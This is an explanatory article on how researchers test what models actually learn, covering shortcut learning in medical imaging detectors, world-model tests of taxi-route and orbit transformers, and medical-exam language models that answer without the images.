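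These detectors probably did little direct harm. According to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*, several hospitals had installed one of the published models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used such models clinically, because they mostly relied on laboratory tests.

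### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had warned of this two years earlier in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained networks on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and tested them on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. Of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 34.2% were labeled "pneumonia", compared with only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

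A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Recognising the hospital helps a model rank patients only when the test includes both hospitals. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH.

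The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The markers that label the left or right side of the body were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and made no mistakes on more than 6,000 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so even a model trained and used in a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

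The researchers then varied only the pneumonia rates. Each training set included 10,000 patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

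The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on X-rays from familiar sources. The network with the lowest score on those sources scored highest on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data was statistically significant in all four unbalanced cases.

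A developer with the NIH and Mount Sinai data could have noticed the problem without outside images by calculating the AUC for each hospital separately. This wasn't possible with the COVID-19 data, because each source contained only positive or only negative X-rays, and an AUC requires both.

### Testing elsewhere and explaining the model

A test at another hospital measures whether a model works somewhere new, which is what a buyer most wants to know, but a low score doesn't identify the cause. The COVID-19 detectors might have failed because of markers in the images, harder cases or different labels, and each would need a different fix. For example, cropping out the markers would not have stopped a model from relying on the position of the shoulders.

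A good score at another hospital can also be misleading, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube in the chest, and many X-rays of pneumothorax in the NIH data show the tube. A network that learned to detect tubes could score well at every hospital with similar records, but in an emergency department it could miss patients who had not yet been treated. Like the lower risk of asthma patients, this pattern comes from the care that patients received.

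DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can score better on both by recognising men. The researchers therefore argue that signs of disease account for less than half of their detectors' performance, since half of it disappeared at other hospitals and part of the rest may come from cues that the datasets share. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the detectors used sex, and an AUC can't be divided neatly among its causes.

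Explanation methods can reveal a shortcut that is present in both the training and test data, because they don't rely on a drop in the model's score. A radiologist who saw a chest tube highlighted on an attribution map would recognise the problem immediately. These methods also work before any outside data exist, which matters with a new disease. In early 2020, a developer with only the first COVID-19 dataset could have seen that the maps highlighted laterality markers.

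However, someone has to know what the highlighted features mean. Anyone might be suspicious of a highlighted letter "L" in a corner, but only someone who knows where radiologists look for COVID-19 would question a highlighted diaphragm. Highlighted lungs could also give false reassurance if one source had processed its images in a way that made lungs look paler. Even with a correct explanation, a hospital has to test the model on patients like its own to find out how many it will misdiagnose.

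### Skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), a later study by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Doctors systematically examined the explanations. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps for consumers. None of the five performed satisfactorily on the only dataset the researchers knew was new to all of them.

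Attribution maps suit this task poorly. Su-In Lee explains in *More than skin deep* (2024) that the relevant features often overlap and appear as textures and tones. The article is a summary from the Allen School, the university department behind the study.

The researchers instead generated counterfactual images. To address CycleGAN's main weakness here, they trained each image generator together with the classifier under study, so that the generator learned which changes affected that classifier's output. They also modified an existing technique to discourage changes that had no effect on the output. For each photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant.

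Two dermatologists independently examined these pairs in random order. They didn't know which version the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and how the two images differed. The researchers combined these notes from thousands of images to describe what each classifier relied on.

All five classifiers used features that dermatologists use. Darker pigmentation in the growth was the most common difference, and it nearly always counted towards melanoma. The surrounding skin also affected the classifiers' output. Hair counted towards "benign" in close-up images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, but sometimes towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs. Darker surrounding skin counted towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs, which may help explain why such classifiers do worse on patients with darker skin. Pinker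 skin counted towards "benign" in some classifiers and "malignant" in others.

The pinkness usually covered the whole image, so the researchers suspected the lighting or the camera's colour settings. To test this, they shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran each classifier again. The outputs moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' notes. The researchers could not edit most of the other features, such as irregular pigment patterns, as cleanly, so the evidence for those depends more on the generator.

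The dermatologists on the team could also explain some of the errors. One classifier called a harmless growth malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pattern, and the dermatologists said they would have taken a tissue sample. Another error, which is much harder to defend, depended partly on the texture of the skin around the growth.

The dermatologists' knowledge didn't always settle whether a classifier should use a feature. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin appear in no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they may indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk. Agreement with the dermatologists also didn't guarantee accuracy, since the app that best matched their judgements of the image pairs was not the most accurate classifier.

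DeGrave and colleagues suggest that developers use such audits to find faults before running expensive tests at several hospitals. Outsiders can't easily run these audits because they need access to the model, and the developers of some other prominent skin-cancer systems declined to share theirs.

### Medical imaging in 2025 and 2026

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no X-ray or scan models ready for clinical use, and warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help. The paper presents software that checks large collections of X-rays and picks out images for a person to review.

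Careful data collection seems to help more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut in a dataset. They showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that none of the networks was built to detect.

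Scores can fall even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from a single institution, where its AUC was 0.76. The AUC fell to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that covered a partly later period. Both figures are far below the 0.99 of the mixed-source detectors, which suggests that the task is much harder when the source of an X-ray doesn't predict the diagnosis.

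A study published in June 2026 tested skin cancer diagnosis on 1,117 cases meant to represent everyday practice. The participating physicians outperformed an older type of neural network, which was right in 65.9% of cases, according to HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that experienced specialists still outperformed the AI systems overall. Such a test is more realistic than one on selected images, but it can't show whether the systems' errors came from hair, lighting or difficult cases.

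Tools for making counterfactual images have improved. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. But a realistic image can still misrepresent the classifier, and *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends checking that counterfactuals are faithful to the model as well as medically plausible.

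Regulators ask for more detail about testing than about how a model works. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. The regulators ask developers to keep test data independent of training data, and to consider whether patients, equipment or hospitals could link the two. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that developers report performance for different groups of patients and give users a short summary of the model's data, results and limits. Neither document is binding.

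The same three regulators published principles on transparency in 2024, asking developers to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A developer whose model nobody can interpret could apparently satisfy this without explaining the model's outputs. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and it requires the data to reflect the setting where people will use the system. Neither duty applies to medical devices yet.

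Testing on independent data, as advised, would probably have revealed that the COVID-19 detectors failed. But a pneumothorax detector that relied on chest tubes could pass the same tests at any number of hospitals. To discover that reliance, someone would need a reason to suspect the tubes and would have to test the detector separately on X-rays taken before treatment.

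## A taxi-route model and its map of Manhattan

Nobody can list everything a model should learn from a chest X-ray, so the researchers who audited the COVID-19 detectors had to judge each suspicious cue separately. A street map, however, shows every intersection and street, so researchers can compare what a model has learned with the complete right answer.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always chose legal turns but did so badly on other tests that the researchers concluded the models were far from having learned the street map. In September 2026, a second group looked inside one of these models and found a largely accurate map.

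### Three models that almost never chose an illegal turn

Vafa and colleagues started from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 stretches of street, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Every training example was a route written as a sequence of symbols: the origin, the destination, the turns ("N", "NW", "E" and so on) and a marker for the end. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next symbol, without giving them a map or coordinates.

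The researchers made three versions of the training data. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths. For the second, they varied the lengths of the streets at random to imitate traffic, which gave 31 million "noisy" shortest paths. The third contained 91 million random walks, which wander through the streets before ending at the destination.

For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time. For all three models, the share of top predictions for the next turn that were legal rounded to 100%. A probe trained on each model's last layer correctly identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

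### Why legal turns reveal so little

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect-4 to explain why the score for single turns can mislead. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows and a "model" picks a column at random, ignoring all earlier moves. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and every guess on those boards is legal. The model would have a nearly perfect score although it contains no information about the board.

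Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that gives a positive probability to exactly the legal next moves in every situation also accepts exactly the legal sequences. But a model that is nearly perfect at predicting legal next moves can be very far from accepting exactly the legal sequences, as the random guesser is.

The test is weak because it looks only one move ahead, and two situations can allow the same next moves but differ much later. In the Connect-4 variant, two boards with few discs have the same legal moves for hundreds of turns. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues built two new tests around such sequences.

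### The compression and distinction tests

The compression test takes two partial routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. If it accepts "east, east, north" after only one of the routes, it has failed to treat the shared intersection as a single place.

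The distinction test uses routes that end in different states. From one intersection, a taxi may be able to go north and then west, while from another, turning west would run it into a building. A model that tracks the taxi's position should accept "north, west" in the first case and reject it in the second.

Formally, a state q is the current intersection together with the destination, and s is a route that leads to q. L^W(q) is the set of continuations that are legal from q in the real world W, and L^m(s) is the set of continuations that the model m accepts after s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main tests.

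The boundary between two states, B^W(q₁, q₂), contains the shortest continuations that tell them apart. These are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, although every shorter beginning of them is legal from both. The model's own boundary, B^m(s₁, s₂), has the same definition with "accepted by the model" in place of "legal". The two scores are

recall = |B^W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L^m(s₁) \ L^m(s₂))| / |B^W(q₁, q₂)|

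precision = |B^m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L^W(q₁) \ L^W(q₂))| / |B^m(s₁, s₂)|

The bars count the members of a set, and A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. Suppose four continuations separate two intersections on the real map, and three of them also separate the intersections in the model. The model's recall is then 0.75. If the model's own boundary has five members and only three of them separate the intersections on the real map, its precision is 0.6.

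In the compression test, both routes lead to the same state, so the same continuations are valid after each. Precision is therefore 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimated this by sampling 30 continuations after one route and checking every symbol in them after the other. The pair fails if the model gives any symbol a probability below the threshold.

This is a strict standard. If each of the 30 continuations has 50 symbols, and each symbol has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below the threshold, the pair will pass only about 47% of the time. A model can therefore get a low compression score even if its predictions are rarely inconsistent.

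| Training routes | Top next turn legal | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% (rounded) | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% (rounded) | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% (rounded) | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-path models did poorly on all the new tests. The random-walk model could distinguish different places but failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of the compression tests when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so the disagreements appeared further along the routes.

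The same tests revealed a difference between two models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. Both nearly always chose legal moves, but the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and the other scored 0.98. Varied data helped with both Othello and taxi routes, probably because championship players, like drivers on shortest paths, explore only a small part of what the rules allow.

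### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They had the model produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and gave them to an algorithm that places streets between Manhattan's real intersections. The algorithm used real streets whenever it could and invented one only if a route required it. Some streets on the resulting map were labelled "northwest" but ran east, and others would need flyovers.

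A few random errors might produce such a map even if the model were otherwise sound. To check this, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate and drew a map from them. This map was much closer to the real one. Errors scattered evenly over all turns therefore do not explain the model's map, but the test does not rule out errors that cluster in particular situations, which later turned out to matter.

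For a driver, detours are the more practical test. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it had rated least likely, while keeping the destination within reach. Detours at 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and detours at 10% of turns cut it to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, with 93% of its routes valid when half of the turns were detours, but its share fell to 51% when 75% were.

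The detours put the shortest-path models in positions that were rare in their training data, because a driver following a shortest path doesn't drive away from the destination. A road closure would put a real car in similar positions.

### Reading the taxi's position from inside the model

A driver can take a wrong turn because her map is wrong or because she has misjudged her position on an accurate one. The researchers' tests could not distinguish between these two causes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas therefore examined the random-walk model's internal states in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a preprint that other researchers have had little time to check.

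As the model processes a route, it computes a list of 1,600 numbers for each symbol and updates the list through 48 layers. Beckmann and colleagues looked for the taxi's position in these lists. For each intersection v, they averaged the lists from many visits to it, which gave c_v, and subtracted the average over all intersections, c̄. The difference,

u_v = c_v − c̄,

is a direction that stands for that intersection. To read the position from a new state, they found the intersection whose average was closest. At layer 18 this was right 99.7% of the time on held-out rides. They also counted how many intersections they could read reliably, and 99.6% of them reached an accuracy of at least 90%.

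To find out whether the model also uses this signal, the second condition for a representation, Beckmann and colleagues tried an intervention they call teleportation. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one turn away from the same destination but in different directions. The taxi drove to X, and they then edited the internal state h at layer 11:

h ← h + αu_T − βu_X

This adds the signal for T and removes the signal for X, each at a strength of 1.5. If the model uses the signal, it should choose the turn that leads from T to the destination, even though the symbols it has received still indicate that it is at X.

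It did so in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of trials when given the signals of random intersections. In the full test, teleportation worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections. This is strong evidence that the model's next turn depends on the position it represents. The intervention also had to produce a specific predicted result for each intersection, which is less likely to happen by accident than a general change in the output.

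A map also needs streets, and the researchers could recover an intersection's exact set of legal turns from its signal in 99.4% of cases. To find out where each turn leads, they trained probes to predict the next intersection from the current state. The probes' predictions were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. The researchers also inserted the signal for one intersection, fed the model a turn, and measured which other signal grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the signal for the intersection that the turn leads to.

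The evidence for streets is weaker than for intersections. In a smaller model trained on the same routes, results on the insertion test got worse during training while results from the probes got better, so at least one of the two is a poor measure. Beckmann and colleagues blame the insertion test, because it gives the model only one earlier position and the model normally relies on several. When they erased the position signals from earlier in a ride of about 30 turns, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. It was 91.7% when they kept only the last six signals.

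### A signal that points to the destination

Knowing which turns are legal does not get a taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate signal for direction. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the compass bearing θ_b of the destination, averaged the internal states in each group to get μ_b, and combined the averages into two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

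The angle of the current state on the plane formed by these axes gives the bearing, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set the angle, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction with a similar error. When they removed the plane, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached distant destinations 23% of the time, down from 94%. Removing a random plane made no difference.

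A test that counts legal turns would have missed the loss of this signal, because the model could have kept generating legal turns around Manhattan indefinitely.

### Overlapping position signals

If the map is mostly right, the illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to interference. The model represents about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so it cannot give each intersection a direction at right angles to all the others. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The model packs the signals more tightly than it has to. Most of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is only 48 degrees.

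At that angle, the neighbour registers about 67% of any signal meant for the true intersection. If the true signal has a strength of 400, the neighbour registers 268, and the model mistakes one for the other only if noise raises the neighbour's reading by more than 132 relative to the true intersection's. If the true signal drops to 200, the neighbour registers 134, and noise of more than 66 is enough.

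The true signal does become much weaker when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. This almost never happens in ordinary rides, because half of the training rides start within about 9 turns of the destination. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the typical distance was 32 turns. These late and distant positions made up 5.4% of the positions in those rides but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. The comparison with evenly corrupted routes could not rule out errors that cluster like this.

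The mistakes would be more frequent if the overlaps were random. The intersections fall into 104 groups according to which turns are legal, and the signal for 91% of intersections is closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other group. If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, its next turn is still legal, and the earlier position signals can correct the model's position afterwards. This also explains how a model can be wrong about where it is without lowering its single-turn score.

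To test the explanation, Beckmann and colleagues edited the model just before its illegal turns. Clearing the noise among the position signals cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Throughout the tests, they also strengthened the correct signal after every turn.

| Test of the random-walk model | Unedited | Correct signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
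| Long routes without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour routes that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the failures on long routes but only a quarter of those on detours. Some of the remaining failures did not involve illegal turns. In about a tenth of the detour rides, for example, the model stopped in the wrong place. So interference explains the illegal turns well but failures in general less well. The edit is also not a practical repair, because the researchers had to work out the taxi's true position and supply it after each turn. It does suggest a remedy, which is to train on more long rides that are still far from their destination.

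For the same model and the same rate of detours, one group reported a detour figure of 51% in 2024 and the other reported 63.1% in 2026. The margin of error in the earlier paper implies a sample of about 100 routes, compared with 1,000 in the later one. Chance could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

### Whether the model has learned the map

Beckmann and colleagues also question the compression test. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed it. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model at the end of both routes. The disagreement arose later, as the sampled continuations reached difficult positions. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the test partly measures how hard the rest of the journey is. The test can also overrate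 a bad model, because two routes can agree on continuations that are wrong. Very early in the training of a smaller model, fewer than 2% of its long routes were free of illegal turns, yet it scored 0.40.

These objections seem right, but they don't overturn the earlier result. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map as accepting every legal route and no others, which the random-walk model doesn't do. Beckmann and colleagues use "map" to mean what the model's internal states contain. The first sense matters to a passenger on a closed road, but an engineer who has to fix the model needs the second, because better street data would not help a model that fails to track its position.

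The internal tests give a different picture of the other two models.

| Training routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where teleportation usually works | Exact set of legal turns recovered | Long routes without an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 22.3% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 91.5% |

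All three models had nearly perfect scores for single turns, but the shortest-path models had no usable map of most of the city. The random-walk model had such a map and still failed on hard journeys. So neither a high score nor failures showed whether a model had learned the map.

The figures of 12.7% and 17.1% should be read with care, because Vafa and colleagues had read the position correctly from the same two models in more than 90% of cases. They used a trained probe, which can pick out any pattern that identifies the intersection, while Beckmann and colleagues compared each state with simple averages. When Beckmann and colleagues tried both methods on the shortest-path model, the probe was right in 92.3% of cases and the averages in 53.9%. But teleporting the taxi worked only 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the averages. So the information is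 present in the shortest-path model, but the model's turns don't depend on it in any way that these edits could control, and an auditor who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the model had a map.

Training records for the smaller random-walk model show that good turns can come before a map. After 1,500 steps, the signal for an intersection gave the right set of legal turns 87% of the time, but the researchers could reliably read only 9% of the intersections, and almost none of the model's long routes were free of illegal turns. Both the routes and the reading of positions improved over the following hundreds of thousands of steps. A developer who relied on the set of legal turns to decide when to end training would have ended it far too early.

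### Changing the training to produce a better map

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that predicting the next symbol does not require a transformer to summarise its position, because it can look back at every earlier symbol and work out each turn afresh from whichever ones help. They add a second task, in which a small extra network must predict the model's next internal state from its current state and the next symbol alone. The network can do this only if the current state already holds everything relevant about the past. They prove that a model which does both tasks perfectly must summarise the past this way.

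Beckmann and colleagues compared this training with ordinary training in two models of the same size. The extra task slightly raised detour success, from 77.5% to 78.5%, and compression, from 0.523 to 0.556. It had a clearer effect on mistaken positions, reducing them from 0.56% of steps to 0.24%. Both models did better on detours than the much larger original, perhaps because they were trained on six passes through the data instead of one.

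*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several turns at once improves compression, and that adding a technique called latent semantic enhancement improves it further and makes routes more robust to detours. But the detours in its tests replace only 1% of turns, a rate the original random-walk model already handled almost perfectly.

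### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions very well without knowing why they moved this way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to problems Kepler's rules did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this history to test whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

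They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed still.

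Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model learned something new. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on a small new dataset. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the positions in our solar system and had it predict the force at the others. If its internal states had already captured masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough. The predictions were poor.

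They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which predicts the force at a point from the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times.

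The comparison shows that the task was feasible with the right information. The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they look. They don't reveal a rule inside the model, because a search of this kind will return something strange for almost any set of bad predictions. A second model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did just as badly, so the failure didn't depend on the suns being so heavy that they hardly move.

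The researchers call this kind of test an inductive bias probe, because it examines which patterns a model tends to assume when it has few examples. It differs from the probes that read internal states. In its simplest form, for domains with a finite number of states, it fine-tunes copies of a model on many small datasets D in which the answer is yes or no and depends only on the true state. With φ(x) for the state after input x and m_D(x) for the fine-tuned model's yes-or-no answer, it measures

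- how often m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- how often m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

These correspond to compression and distinction, but they apply to what the model learns next instead of to its existing predictions.

On Othello, transformers and other networks did poorly on this test even though nearly all their moves were legal. They tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned only enough about the board to choose a move. But the Manhattan model also groups places by their legal turns and still tells nearly all of them apart, so grouping alone does not show that a network lacks the other details. The trained Othello transformer may have learned some of them. It scored no better on the test than an untrained one, but when both had to learn which player had more tiles, it was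 right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

### Why the orbit model may have failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure on how the original experiment represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. The model therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from examples. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned it only roughly, and that its internal states represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a model can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

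They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first the errors built up so quickly that predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding small random errors to the earlier positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to correct for mistakes. Finally, they changed how many earlier positions a network could use.

| Earlier positions available | How well a probe could read the force (R²) | How well a probe could read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
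|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

R² is 1 if the probe's readings are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done, when it was given a long history, but it computed something close to Newton's force when it was given only two positions.

The second finding is less impressive than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

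r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. A network that receives only the last two positions and predicts the next one well therefore has to compute something very close to the force. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes cases in which the task itself demands the quantity in question, and this case comes near to that. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes. They did not change the force inside the network to see whether the predicted path would bend, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position, and they acknowledge that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for.

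Their experiments still show that a failure like the one in 2025 can come from a particular design choice, so it doesn't prove that transformers cannot learn such laws. They also show that the more accurate network may not be the one that learned the more general rule. The networks with a long history made smaller errors because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose by test error would pick one of these networks. It would work well for a single planet orbiting a sun, but not if a second heavy planet nearby pulled the first off its ellipse.

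## Language models: correct answers and the reasons they give

The taxi and orbit models learned by predicting the next item in a sequence. Large language models learn in much the same way from text on nearly every subject, including medicine. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the leading models now score too close to the maximum on MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of US licensing exams, for the test to distinguish between them.

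Medical knowledge, unlike Manhattan, has no complete map to compare these models with, so researchers have altered the exam questions to see which parts the models depend on. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which might seem to make such tests unnecessary.

### Medical questions without the image

Many medical exam questions come with an X-ray, a photograph of a rash or some other image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models, with and without the images, on 1,141 multiple-choice questions from the medical journal JAMA and 743 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They separately tested the models on 175 of the NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly from the text alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did much worse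 even with the images.

| Model | JAMA, with and without image | NEJM, with and without image | 175 questions that need the image, with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 and 83 | 81 and 68 | 66 and 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 and 75 | 80 and 65 | 67 and 37 |
| o3 | 85 and 83 | 81 and 67 | 62 and 38 |
| o4-mini | 80 and 78 | 76 and 66 | 59 and 34 |
| GPT-4o | 70 and 69 | 67 and 37 | 46 and 3 |

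The JAMA scores probably reflect the questions more than the models. Clinicians rated most of those questions as answerable from the case description, so a good doctor might not need the image either.

The 175 selected questions are better evidence. Each has five options, so random guessing would yield about 35 correct answers. GPT-5 got 66 right without seeing any image, a gap that chance would almost never produce. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. A doctor would want it to refuse, but the scoring counts refusals as errors.

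Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 20%, exactly the guessing rate. The original wrong options must have helped it find the right one. It may have recognised published questions from its training data by their options, or it may have learned how question writers choose wrong answers. This test can't separate the two explanations. With the images, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model that can use the picture can easily rule out unrelated options.

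Two of the researchers' other results are weaker than they suggest. When they shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's score without images fell by 5.7 points, which they attribute to reliance on answer positions. But its score with images rose by 4.6 points, so much of both changes may be noise. In the other test, they replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to pair images with answers instead of interpreting them. However, a model that kept its old answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 evidently used the new image about half the time. Some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

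### Clues in the answer options

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the clues by studying 7,706 questions from six medical collections. Across 13 versions of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the whole question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

One clue was length, because exam writers often make the right option longer and more specific than the others so that it is defensible. Wang and colleagues found 306 questions like this and edited the options so that the right one no longer stood out, without changing the image, the case description or the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, the extra errors should have spread over all the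 wrong options. The researchers acknowledge that the edits may also have made some wrong options more believable.

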